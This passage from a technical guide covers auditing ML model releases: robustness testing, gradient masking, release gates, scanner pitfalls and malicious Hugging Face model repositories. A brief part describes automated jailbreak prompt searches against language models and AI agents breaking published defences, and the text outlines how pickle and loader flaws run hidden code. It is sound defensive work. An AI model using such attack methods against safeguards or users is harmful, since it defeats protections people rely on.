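A team can compare two releases more precisely by attacking both on the same photographs. Suppose the new release fails on 25 that the old one got right and succeeds on 5 that the old one got wrong. The comparison depends only on these 30 photographs. The difference of 20 is 3.7 times its standard error of about √30, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the margins of error around the overall scores of 45% and 43% overlap.

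Some reports give the attack's success rate instead of robust accuracy. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly before the attack and 450 after it, the attack's success rate is 50%, because it succeeded on half of the 900. The robust accuracy is 45%, because the model still classifies 450 of the 1,000 correctly. The audit should state which measure it uses.

These margins do not account for the possibility of a better attack. Adding another attack on the same 1,000 photographs can lower the score but never raise it, so 45% is an upper limit on the score for those photographs. The record should include the norm, the size limit, the attacks and their versions, the number of steps and restarts, and the number of photographs.

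### Gradient masking

A model can also score well because the attack relies on a gradient that doesn't lead it to adversarial examples, though many may exist. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by accident.

Suppose a model's output for the correct class is 200 higher than for any other class. The usual loss converts outputs to probabilities, and the next class gets a probability of about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores this as zero, so the gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the outputs by 100 keeps the predicted class the same but reduces the difference to 2, which makes the gradient usable. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Its gradient was zero for almost every pixel value, and rescaling the outputs was enough to measure its robustness much more accurately.

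Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of those completely and one partly. They identified three causes and developed a way round each:

| Cause | Example | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| A step with no usable gradient | Rounding when software compresses an image | Keep the real step when computing the answer, but pretend it leaves the image unchanged when computing the gradient |
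| Randomness | Resizing each image by a random amount | Average the gradient over many random draws |
| A very long chain of calculations | Cleaning the image over and over before classifying it | Rewrite the problem so that the gradient doesn't have to pass through the whole chain |

The first cause could easily affect the traffic-sign system. If the car compresses each photograph before classifying it, an attack on the whole system may stall at the compression's rounding step even though the model itself is weak against attacks.

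Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) checked its own model for all five, and its results show what a healthy pattern looks like:

| Warning sign | Healthy result |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | Accuracy was 76.31% after one step and 43.65% after twenty |
| Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks | Accuracy was 59.17% on images made with another model, against 43.65% |
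| An attack with no size limit sometimes fails | Accuracy fell to 0% |
| Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack missed | 100 random samples per image found none |
| A larger size limit doesn't help the attack | Accuracy was 43.65%, 10.70%, 0.49% and 0% at limits of 8, 16, 32 and 64 |

The random-sampling check was weak, since Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 samples or more.

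The second sign is easy to look for in AutoAttack's output, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. One defence, k-winners-take-all, switches off all but the strongest signals in each layer. In *Mind the box*, the two APGD attacks each left it with about 32% accuracy, but Square Attack left it with 20.2%. On RobustBench's infinity-norm list, its accuracy is 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% after 30 restarts of Square Attack.

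A model that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported that its defence passed checks of this kind and concluded that there was no masking, but RobustBench lists the defence's robust accuracy as 0.28%. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes another defence, which adds random noise inside the network and showed none of the five signs. Most of its apparent robustness disappeared when the attack averaged the gradient over many draws of the noise. An auditor should reject a score that comes with any of the signs, but their absence isn't enough reason to accept it.

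### Auto-ART and fast screening

A full AutoAttack run can take over an hour on a large model, so a quick way to find weak models first would be useful. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents a free tool from April 2026 that screens a model before attacking it. It takes the model's feature vectors for 500 images and computes

(distance between classes − distance within classes) / distance between classes.

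A high value means the classes are compact and far apart, which should make it harder to push an image from one class to another.

Talluri ranked ten CIFAR-10 models by this value and compared the ranking with AutoAttack's. The agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, so about 41 of the 45 pairs of models were in the same order in both rankings. Talluri reports that the screening takes about 12 seconds per model and AutoAttack takes 360, a thirtyfold speedup. However, a separate table gives 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack on the largest model, so the true speedup is unclear.

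The evidence for the screening step is thin. Talluri set its thresholds using the same ten models, all of them trained to resist attacks. The test didn't include an ordinary model, which might also have compact, well-separated classes even with 0% robust accuracy.

It is even less certain that the tool's masking detector works. Talluri reports a 92% detection rate on 12 known cases, but chose the main threshold to reach that rate on those same cases. The detector's main signal of masking is a large average gradient, but vanishing gradients, a common form of masking, would make the average small. The detector flagged two of the ten models, but RobustBench lists no attack that does better than AutoAttack on either.

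Auto-ART's tests with several norms are more useful. Averaged over the ten models:

| Measure | Change from the infinity-norm score |
|---|---|
| Average over all norms | 12.3 points lower |
| Worst norm | 23.5 points lower |

The gap between average and worst-case robustness is 11.2 points. The paper's abstract gives it as 23.5, but that is the drop from the infinity-norm score to the worst-norm score. Both figures depend on the size limits for each norm, and there is no agreed way to make those limits equivalent. Robustness was lowest under the 1-norm in every profile Talluri shows, which fits the result for Carmon's model. An audit that tests several norms should report the lowest score, because an attacker will choose the norm that works.

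### Attacks adapted to the defence

AutoAttack uses the same procedure on every model, so a defence can happen to interfere with it. MeanSparse, an addition to finished models that blocks small variations in their internal signals, seemed to improve several of the best ones. RobustBench also lists results from attacks that allow for the blocking, including one for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, on RobustBench's separate list:

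| Model | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best CIFAR-10 model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another CIFAR-10 model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Best CIFAR-100 model | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

When tested with AutoAttack, the defence improved each of the three models by one to two points. Under the adapted attack, all three did slightly worse than without the defence.

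Other defences have lost much more. Some systems use an image generator to clean each input before classifying it. Talluri recounts that in 2025, when Kassis and colleagues computed the gradient through the cleaning step correctly and tested enough random draws, the apparent robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote over several cleaned copies.

Adapted attacks don't fit easily into an automated audit, because someone has to study the defence first and, as RobustBench says, they "cannot be standardized by definition". A practical compromise is to run AutoAttack on every release and have a specialist write an adapted attack whenever the team adds a detector, a cleaning step or randomness.

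AI agents may take over some of this work. Talluri reports that in 2025 Carlini and colleagues tested whether agents could break published defences. The best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of defences in real research code. A stronger language model broke 21% of the defences in real code. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these figures probably understate what an attacker can automate today.

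### How robust the best models are

In April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% under the strongest known attack. It misclassified more than a quarter of these very simple images when they were altered in ways people would barely notice. The best CIFAR-100 model classified 42.66% correctly under attack.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a top ImageNet score of 62.12% with a smaller limit of 4/255. That model uses MeanSparse and its score comes from AutoAttack alone, so the score may be too high. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

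Robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 184 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a closely related design. Under the infinity-norm, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the same design. Without those comparisons, the gap was similar or somewhat smaller.

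The traffic-sign team should therefore be careful about training its model to resist small changes to every pixel. This training could make the model several percentage points less accurate in everyday driving, while defending against an attack that nobody outside the car can carry out. The model might also still be vulnerable to stickers.

### Certified bounds

An attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. A lower bound comes from certificates, which are proofs that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer for a particular image. For the linear model, the proof only requires checking that the image's score is further from zero than e times the 1-norm of the weights.

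A verification program can calculate the range of values that each layer of a network could produce from all the allowed versions of an image. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the image is safe. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the real ones, and the excess grows from layer to layer, so the program often can't prove that a safe image is safe.

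RobustBench includes one model that its developers trained to be easy to verify. Its results are:

- 44.73% on unaltered images
- 32.64% under attack
- 32.24% with a proof

The true robust accuracy on that test set must lie within a 0.4-point range. The best attack-tested model scores 73.71%, more than twice as high, but that score does not rule out a much lower true value.

Randomised smoothing works for networks of any size. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If that answer has a probability of at least p, no change with a 2-norm below

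σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the limit is 0.58. Random noise helps here because it is part of the classifier, and an attacker has to change the outcome of the whole vote.

The guarantee covers smaller changes than a 2-norm of 0.58 may suggest. If an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a small colour image equally, the guarantee holds only up to about 2.7/255 per value, a third of the usual infinity-norm limit. The system also estimates p from a sample, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong. It may need to classify hundreds of copies of each photograph, which could be too slow for a moving car.

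Certificates can also be wrong if the software that produces them has bugs. Talluri cites work by He and colleagues that found bugs in three established verification programs. Even a correct certificate covers only changes within the stated norm and size, so a certificate for small pixel changes does not cover an attack that uses a sticker.

### Tabular data and language models

For tables of data, a single limit on the total change makes little sense because the columns have different units and some are much easier to alter than others. A fraudster can split a payment into smaller ones but can't make a new bank account ten years old. The audit should set a limit for each column based on what the attacker could change and how easily, and reject combinations of values that couldn't occur. Many models for tabular data are built from decision trees, which have no useful gradient, so the attack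 has to search for changes using only the model's outputs.

There is no agreed measure of a small change to text, because adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and a complete rewrite can preserve it. An attacker who wants a language model to give harmful answers also has no reason to keep the change small. Audits therefore usually send the model a collection of hostile prompts and count how often it complies.

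Fixed collections of prompts become outdated quickly because developers can train their models to refuse the published prompts and attackers keep inventing new ones. Talluri reports that Geisler and colleagues raised the success rate of an automatic prompt search against a defended model from 2% to 50% by changing the search's goal. An audit that used only the older search would have made the model look almost completely safe.

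The audit should include an automated search that generates new prompts for the model being tested, and its report should give the number of attempts allowed. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would succeed at least once 87% of the time.

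## Running the checks as one pipeline and deciding what blocks release

The six checks protect a release only if they run in a safe order on the same files. The team also has to decide beforehand which results will block the release, because after months of work they may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

### The order and the reasons for it

An audit script could follow this outline:

```
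copy the release to storage that only the audit can write to
1  compare every digest and signature with the pinned values
2  list everyone who can change the files, data and code
3  scan every file without loading it
   if step 1, 2 or 3 fails or gives no answer: stop
4  load the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords
5  screen the training data
6  test for backdoors, then for robustness
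7  compare the digests again, then write and sign the record
```

Steps 1 to 3 treat the model as plain bytes, so code hidden in it normally cannot run. They are also much faster than the robustness test, so the team spends seconds instead of hours on a bad file.

Step 4 needs an isolated machine because scanners miss some malicious files. Steps 5 and 6 come later because they need a model that is safe to open. The better outlier and label checks use the model's feature vectors or predictions. The second digest comparison, in step 7, shows whether anyone changed the files during the audit.

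The traffic-sign team runs steps 1 to 4 on the base model when it downloads it. The team then screens its photographs, fine-tunes the model, and runs steps 1 to 4 again on the new weights before testing them for backdoors and robustness.

### What goes wrong in another order

Suppose the team starts with the robustness test because it is the slowest. The test loads the base model's pickle file, which runs hidden code with the permissions of the audit job. The hidden code copies the job's cloud token, replaces the model file with a clean one and rewrites the stored digests. The scanner then examines the clean file and finds nothing. The team signs a record saying the model passed, while the attacker has a token that can change the next release. Once the team discovers this, it has to rebuild the machine, replace every key the machine held and discard all the results.

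If the checks had run in the right order, the scanner would probably have flagged the file first. If it had missed the file, the code would have run on a machine with nothing to steal and no access to the records.

Loading files without checking them was common. NVIDIA examined about 3.5 million code files that people ran between 2020 and 2023 on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. It found more than 45,000 places where the code loaded pickle files through common data libraries, and no use of the standard libraries for adversarial testing. NVIDIA advised teams that must use pickle to verify each file's integrity without loading it.

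Other ordering mistakes do less obvious damage. If the team compresses the model after the robustness test, it releases weights that nobody has tested. If it scans a download and then downloads the model again for training, the second file may differ from the first.

### Unfinished scans

Each check should have three possible results: pass, fail and no answer. A scan gives no answer when it times out, crashes, skips part of a file or doesn't support the format. The release gate must stop the release when this happens, because an attacker can often cause it deliberately, for example by making a file too large to scan. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate with similar outcomes: allow, quarantine and block. A file with missing evidence goes into quarantine until someone supplies the evidence or rejects the file.

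It helps to record a scan's completion status separately from its findings. Palo Alto Networks' *Scan status reference* describes a product that does this, with one field for the policy verdict and another that shows which scanners ran or failed.

Scripts often lose this information when they read a tool's exit code, the number that a program returns when it finishes. Three free tools use the same numbers differently:

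| Exit code | ModelAudit | mlsec | Purser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No issues | No anomalies | Pass or warning |
| 1 | Issues found | Error | Findings serious enough to fail |
| 2 | Scan error | Anomalies found | Blocked by the team's policy |
| 3 | Not used | Not used | Error |

ModelAudit returns exit code 1 when it finds something, while mlsec returns it when it fails to run. A script that handles one tool's exit codes correctly can therefore let the other tool's errors through.

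The examples that come with a tool can also be unsafe to copy. The first GitHub example in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration*, part of the documentation for ModelAudit, adds `|| true` to the scan command, which discards the exit code. A later step counts the problems in the saved results, but it has several gaps:

- If one scan crashes before it saves a result, that file adds nothing to the count.
- The script names each result after the model file without its folder, so `base/model.pkl` and `release/model.pkl` overwrite each other's results.
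- It selects files by extension and leaves out `.ckpt` and `.joblib`, both of which ModelAudit's own documentation rates as high risk.
- It lets warnings through. Promptfoo's *Advanced Usage* shows "File too large to scan" and "Unknown or unhandled format" as warnings, so the script might release a file that nobody scanned.

A GitLab example in Promptfoo's documentation is safer. It saves the exit code, stops if the scan failed, and then blocks the release if there is a critical finding. A strict mode blocks on any finding. But ModelAudit flagged nearly all the harmless files in the eBay test, so strict mode could block most releases that contain custom objects.

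The team should test whatever script it uses with a harmless file that imitates an attack, a file in an unsupported format, and a scan whose time limit is too short for it to finish. All three should stop the release.

### Why an average score is dangerous

Some reports combine all the results into one score. Suppose the traffic-sign release gets these marks out of 100:

| Check | Mark |
|---|---|
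| File identity | 100 |
| Write access | 100 |
| Hidden code | 0 (the scanner found malware) |
| Data quality | 95 |
| Backdoors | 95 |
| Robustness | 80 |
| **Average** | **78** |

A gate that requires an average score of 75 can release a model file containing malware if its other scores are high enough. Giving the hidden-code check more weight only raises the scores needed elsewhere to offset a failure. Each check therefore needs its own rule, and the release should pass only if it satisfies all of them.

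### How false alarms add up

Requiring every check to pass also means that a false alarm from any one of them can block a good release. If n independent checks each raise a false alarm on a share a of clean releases, the share of clean releases they block is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| False alarms per check | 1 check | 6 checks | 10 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 26% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 6% | 10% |
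| 0.5% | 0.5% | 3% | 5% |

If ten checks each raised false alarms on 5% of clean releases, independently of one another, together they would block about 40% of clean releases. A team that sees this many false alarms will soon start overriding the gate. The actual share depends on how much the alarms overlap, ranging from 5% if all ten checks flag the same releases to 50% if no two ever flag the same one. Scanners often flag the same unusual files, so adding a second scanner may block fewer extra releases than it would if the alarms were independent.

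With a false-alarm rate of 0.5% instead of 5%, each check would block fewer clean releases but would usually miss more attacks. For uncertain results, it is better to have a person review each alarm before it blocks a release. If reviewers dismiss nine out of ten false alarms, the rate per check still falls to 0.5%, and ten checks together block about 5% of clean releases. Reviewers will sometimes dismiss a real attack too, so they should record their reasons.

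### Setting the thresholds

Digests and permissions give definite answers, so the gate can act on them immediately. Outlier scores and backdoor tests almost always flag something, so a rule that allowed no flags would block nearly every release. The traffic-sign team could use these rules:

| Check | Blocks immediately | Goes to a reviewer first |
|---|---|---|
| File identity | Wrong digest, invalid signature, extra file | First download of an unsigned model |
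| Write access | A file that everyone can change, an unknown writer | Permissions that look loose but have no effect |
| Hidden code | A call that runs commands, an unfinished scan | An unfamiliar import |
| Data quality | Records that break the schema, a photograph in both training and test sets | Outliers and suspect labels |
| Backdoors | Poisoned photographs that a person has confirmed | A suspicious class or reconstructed patch |
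| Robustness | A score below the agreed minimum | Signs of gradient masking |

The team has to allow for chance in the robustness score. If the minimum is 45% on 1,000 test photographs, a model whose true robust accuracy is 47% will fail about 10% of the time, and one at exactly 45% will fail about half the time.

Teams can also block a release if it scores much worse than the previous one. mlsec supports this by storing a baseline and comparing each new model with it. The team should not replace the baseline after every release, because a model that loses one point per release would then always pass a two-point limit, even after losing ten points over ten releases. Also comparing each release with a fixed baseline would reveal the decline.

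Nobody should repeat a random test until it passes. If a test catches a bad model 80% of the time, the model has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts. Retrying a scan that timed out is reasonable, but the record should include every attempt.

### Waivers

A waiver is permission to release a model despite a particular finding. Teams need them because some alarms are harmless and some risks are acceptable for a short time. A useful waiver states:

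- the finding and the digest of the file it concerns
- the reason, with any evidence
- who approved it, which should not be the person who wants the release to go out
- the date it expires
- any extra protection in the meantime

Including the file's digest in a waiver makes the waiver stop applying when the file changes. The traffic-sign team might write a waiver for the `getattr` call in its base model after somebody has read the surrounding instructions and found them harmless. Turning off the rule that flags `getattr` would be quicker, but the scanner would then ignore every future use of the function, including malicious ones. Purser, a free tool that applies a team's policy to model files, lets users set any of its rules to "ignore", and ModelAudit lets them exclude whole scanners, so an auditor should read these settings as carefully as the results.

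Waivers are worth counting because if a team waives the same finding on most releases, the rule is probably wrong or the team is ignoring a real problem. Tan and colleagues plan to measure how often teams make exceptions to their gate's policy. No one should be able to waive confirmed malware or an unexplained change of digest.

### Which changes require which checks

Running every check after every small change would be slow, but a team that decides informally what to skip will eventually skip something important. The safest method is to record the digest of everything a check depends on, including the tool's version and settings, and rerun the check whenever a digest changes.

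| Change | Checks to run again |
|---|---|
| New or relabelled photographs | Data quality, then everything for the retrained model |
| New weights, including compressed ones | File identity, write access, hidden code, backdoors, robustness |
| New version of a library that loads the model or resizes photographs | Hidden code, accuracy and robustness |
| Edited class names or routing rules | File identity, write access and a short accuracy test |
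| New team member, token or storage location | Write access |
| New scanner version or newly discovered attack | The affected check, on every model in use |

A library update can matter even when the weights stay the same. A new version might resize photographs slightly differently, which changes the numbers that reach the model, or it might change which functions a restricted loader allows.

An attacker who can edit saved results can make a check appear to have passed. ModelAudit saves results by default, but `--no-cache` turns this off. A release audit should use that option or keep the saved results where only the audit can write.

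### Defences that interfere with each other

Adding a defence also changes the system, sometimes in unexpected ways. In *Landseer*, Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues (2026) looked at 35 published defences for machine-learning models and tried to combine them. Eleven had no public code, and the researchers could reproduce only 14. They then tested 11 defences in more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

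The effect of a combination often depended on when each defence acted. Removing outliers before adversarial training improved both defences by more than 5%, but removing backdoors after adversarial training made at least one of the two defences clearly worse. Combining adversarial training with a second robustness defence applied after training worked much better than using either alone.

Sometimes even the order of two defences within one stage mattered. For example, removing outliers before watermarking, which trains a model to carry a hidden mark of ownership, generally gave better results when developers also used certain other defences. When they used only these two, the order made no clear difference.

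Some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. Sharma and colleagues counted any change above 2% as interference, but accepted differences of up to 3% as normal variation when they reproduced a published result. They also used only one dataset and one small model, so the traffic-sign team can't assume the same combinations will help or hurt its own classifier. The team should test the finished system with all its defences in place, and repeat the backdoor and robustness tests whenever it adds, removes or reorders a defence.

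Many of the combinations in the study began with the same steps. To save time, the program gave each step an identifier based on its tool, settings and inputs, and reused the saved output when identifiers matched. The same rule applies to repeating audit checks.

### What existing tools cover

No tool in this comparison runs all six checks. Their documentation describes the following coverage, which is different from measured performance:

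| Check | mlsec 2.0.0 | NullSec ModelAudit 0.1.0 | Promptfoo's ModelAudit 0.2.45 | CircleCI recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File identity | Hashes files during export | Compares a file with a given digest | Lists digests of scanned files | Compares a model with a digest made in the same run |
| Write access | None | None | None | Looks for passwords in code |
| Hidden code | Checks exported ONNX models, converts others to safetensors | Pickle and Keras files | 44 scanners for many formats | None |
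| Data quality | None | Bias between groups | None | None |
| Backdoors | Odd weights, unusual training behaviour | Neural Cleanse and two other methods | Odd weights | None |
| Robustness | Three attacks, including PGD | "Automated adversarial boundary testing" | None | None |

mlsec covers the most ground for which its documentation gives details, but some of its tests are narrower than they sound. Its poisoning monitor compares machines that are training a model together and looks for one that behaves differently. If the 200 stickered photographs were spread evenly among the machines, all of them would behave alike and the monitor would probably notice nothing. Its example robustness test limits changes to 0.01, or about 2.6/255, whereas the ImageNet leaderboard allows 4/255. The example command gives the size of an image but doesn't name a test set, so a team should find out which images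 the tool attacks before it quotes the score.

NullSec ModelAudit, which is unrelated to Promptfoo's tool of the same name, has the broadest list of advertised features. Its page lists file inspection, backdoor detection, robustness tests, bias tests and reports in three formats, yet the compressed package is only 6.6 kilobytes. It may rely on other libraries for much of this, but users should read the code and test the tool on a model with a known backdoor before trusting these claims.

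Promptfoo's ModelAudit mainly scans for hidden code. According to its documentation, it reports partly scanned files as gaps in coverage and RAR archives as failures, and a release gate should treat them the same way. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit vs ModelScan* reports that ModelAudit found 16 issues in 11 test files and ModelScan found 3. These counts exaggerate the difference, because ModelAudit typically reported two issues for a malicious call that ModelScan reported once. The number of files with a detection, 8 against 3, is a fairer measure, though it doesn't measure false alarms.

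Purser's makers report that it detected every malicious file in their test and flagged none of 79 harmless ones. Even if the 79 were a random sample, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7%. In the documentation, they also advise users to treat a clean scan as "necessary, not sufficient".

The CircleCI recipe comes from the tutorial *Automating machine learning security checks using CI/CD* (Gul, 2025). CircleCI is a service that runs scripts whenever someone changes a project's code. The recipe checks for passwords in the code and for libraries with known flaws, and both checks are worth running alongside a model audit. But its digest check can't detect a change to the model, because the script retrains the model, saves the new model's digest, and then compares the new model with that digest. To fix this, the team should compare the model file it will deploy with a pinned digest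 that the script can't change.

A practical pipeline for the traffic-sign team would use standard commands to check digests and permissions, a dedicated scanner and a restricted loader to guard against hidden code, cleanlab and human review to check the data, and AutoAttack and a sticker test to measure robustness. The team would have to write the gate that connects these checks.

### Signed statements about training

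A gate can examine a finished file, but it usually depends on the publisher's word for how the file was made. Tan and colleagues propose that publishers sign statements about the model and that the gate check them automatically. Training statements would list the data, code, libraries, settings, hardware and times of each run. Release statements would cover the file format, any included code, scan results, test results and the permissions the model needs. Each statement would contain the model's digest, so nobody could attach it to a different file.

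In one example, a team downloads a model in a format that can run code, and the publisher hasn't signed it. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and lists what is missing. The team can then convert the file, ask for a signature, or load it on an isolated machine and watch for suspicious behaviour. Any such behaviour would change the decision from quarantine to block.

The proposal is a position paper without experimental results. Tan and colleagues plan to measure coverage as the share of steps in simulated attacks that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined every file would score 100%, so coverage is useful only together with the false-alarm rate on clean files, which they also plan to measure.

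A signature shows who made a statement, but the statement can still be false. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, use special hardware to reduce this problem:

1. A program that runs beside the training job hashes everything that goes in and comes out.
2. The job runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the computer that isolates it from the machine's operator and measures the software it runs.
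3. At the end of each stage, the program combines the digests and measurements in a record and signs it with a key from the protected environment.
4. Each record includes the digests of the records for its inputs, which links the finished model to its data.
5. A log that nobody can secretly edit stores the records, and a checker follows them back as far as its policy requires.

In preliminary tests on two language-processing models, this slowed training by less than 8%. Saving earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. The main technical gap was that graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training large models, did not yet fully support this kind of measurement.

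These records could help against one kind of undetectable backdoor described by Goldwasser and colleagues, which depends on the trainer secretly choosing numbers that should be random. A record could show that the training program drew the numbers from a source the trainer couldn't control, as long as the hardware worked properly and somebody had reviewed the program.

The signed records would not help against the 200 stickered photographs, because the training job would use exactly the data in the record and every signature would be valid. But if someone later discovered the stickers, the records would show which models had been trained on the photographs. Spoczynski and colleagues also exclude attacks on a model in use, such as adversarial examples.

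### What the audit record should contain

An outsider can repeat the audit only if the record contains more than the results. It should include:

- the digests of the release and the dataset manifest
- each tool's name, version and settings, including which scanners ran
- each tool's full output and exit code
- the test photographs, random starting values and attack settings
- the thresholds, the date the team set them, and any waivers

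Some tools, such as ModelAudit, already produce much of this. ModelAudit can write its results in SARIF, a standard format for security findings. According to Promptfoo, the SARIF file includes the tool's version, the command and the digests of the scanned files. ModelAudit can also produce a bill of materials, which lists components with their digests and licences. Its other main format, JSON, sometimes lists the same problem under both "issues" and "checks", so a report that adds the two together will count that problem twice.

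An outsider who reruns the checks should get the same digests and, from most scanners, the same findings. Robustness scores may differ slightly, because attacks start from random points and processors round numbers differently. The record should state an acceptable margin for these scores, so that a small difference isn't mistaken for tampering.

Other results are harder to repeat. Saved output can show who had write access on the day of the audit, but the outsider has to test the live system to find out who has it now. If the team can't share its photographs, the outsider could run the data checks on the team's machine and confirm that the dataset's digest matches the record.

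The team should sign the record with a key that the machine in step 4 can't reach. The server that runs the model can then reject any release that lacks a signed record for its exact digest.

### Standards and legal duties

Outside readers often want to know how an audit relates to published standards. Three common references are NIST AI 100-2, which is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, the lists from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), and Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems. The six checks correspond to them roughly as follows:

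| Audit check | NIST AI 100-2 | OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10 | Article 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| File identity, write access, hidden code | Supply-chain attacks, model poisoning | Supply-chain attacks, model poisoning | Unauthorised changes to a system's use, outputs or performance |
| Data quality | No attack class | No direct entry | Accuracy, resilience to errors |
| Poisoning and backdoors | Poisoning | Data poisoning, transfer-learning attacks | Data and model poisoning |
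| Robustness | Evasion | Input manipulation | Adversarial examples |
| Not tested | Privacy attacks | Model inversion, membership inference, model theft | Confidentiality attacks |

The last row means that a team can't claim full coverage of any of the three from this audit alone. OWASP has a separate list for applications built on language models. The audit covers that list's entries on supply chains and poisoning and part of the one on prompt injection, but not others, such as giving a model too much power to act. NullSec claims to sort its findings into the categories of the machine-learning list. These labels make a report easier to navigate, but they don't show how well the tool tested for each category.

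Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An automated run can supply measurements, such as recall for each class and accuracy under a named attack, and show that the team repeats them for each release. People have to decide what level is appropriate, which attackers are realistic and whether the system fails safely. They also have to judge whether a system that keeps learning might reinforce its own mistakes.

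The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, Article 15 would not apply directly to the traffic-sign classifier, because cars fall under the EU's vehicle-approval rules. Regulators must still take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules for AI safety components.

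If a company hires an outside auditor, an automated run can give the auditor digests, scan results and test scores to check. The auditor still has to be independent enough to question which tests the company chose and which findings it waived.

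## How known attacks would have fared against the audit

This section applies the six checks to several real attacks and disclosed flaws from 2026. Nobody ran this audit on the files at the time, so each verdict is an inference from published accounts. Most cases involve hidden code, often in an ordinary Python file beside the weights.

### Models with code in the accompanying files

Some models need code that the standard libraries don't include. The publisher can supply it in Python files named in the model's configuration file. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, name a second setting of this kind, `trust_repo`. An auditor should search the team's code for both.

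On 24 November 2026, the security company JFrog reported a fake Llama model that contained a program that steals passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the program was in Python files and in two pickle files. The hidden-code check would almost certainly have stopped this model, because PyTorch's restricted loader blocks both pickle files.

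Five hours later, the same account published a fake Mistral model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. A pickle scanner has nothing to examine in such a model. The audit would still stop it if the script scanned every file and treated an unsupported format as an unfinished scan, but not if the script scanned only model files, selected by extension.

Two cheap additions would make the check more reliable:

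- **Code list.** The script lists every Python file in the download and every configuration setting that names one. The release stops until someone has read the code.
- **Size of the weights.** The script compares the weights with the size that the configuration implies. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a folder without weights fails immediately.

Fake copies of Qwen2, a family of language models from Alibaba, reached far more people. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, summarises an investigation by Pluto Security, which found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The most popular had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though Pluto Security warns that this is not the number of infected servers. The repository contained only a script that installed a cryptocurrency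 miner, and no model. Two companies' scanners checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but missed what the Python code did.

Comparing digests would not have helped, because users received exactly the files that the attacker had published. But the audit sends the first download of an unsigned model to a reviewer, who could have seen that the account did not belong to Alibaba. The reviewer should reach the model through a link on the developer's own website, because a fake model page can look convincing. In May, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reported a malicious copy of an OpenAI release with an almost identical description. The copy had more than 200,000 downloads and was among Hugging Face's top trending repositories.

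*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes an earlier fake, a repository whose only model file was a 10.2-kilobyte pickle that gave an attacker control of the computer. Three days after the upload, some of Hugging Face's scanners had reported "No issue" and the rest were still waiting to run. A gate that required every scan to finish would have held the file back at least until then. The size comparison would have exposed the fake immediately, because even the smallest Qwen2 model needs about a gigabyte, roughly 100,000 times as much.

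### Flaws in the library that loads the model

A team can leave `trust_remote_code` off and still run a stranger's code if the library has a flaw. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, describe several such flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. It has about 7 million downloads a month. The library checked for custom code while downloading a model and then worked out separately which code to load. An attacker only had to make the second step find code that the first had missed:

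| Route | Why the library's check missed the code | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| A file called `None.py` | The loading step turned an empty setting into this file name, but the check didn't | Reading every Python file |
| A change during the download | The library checked the configuration, then fetched the other files in a second request | Pinning the revision |
| Code from a second repository | The check looked only at the first repository's files | Loading without a network connection |
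| A model in a local folder | The check ran only during downloads | Reading every Python file |

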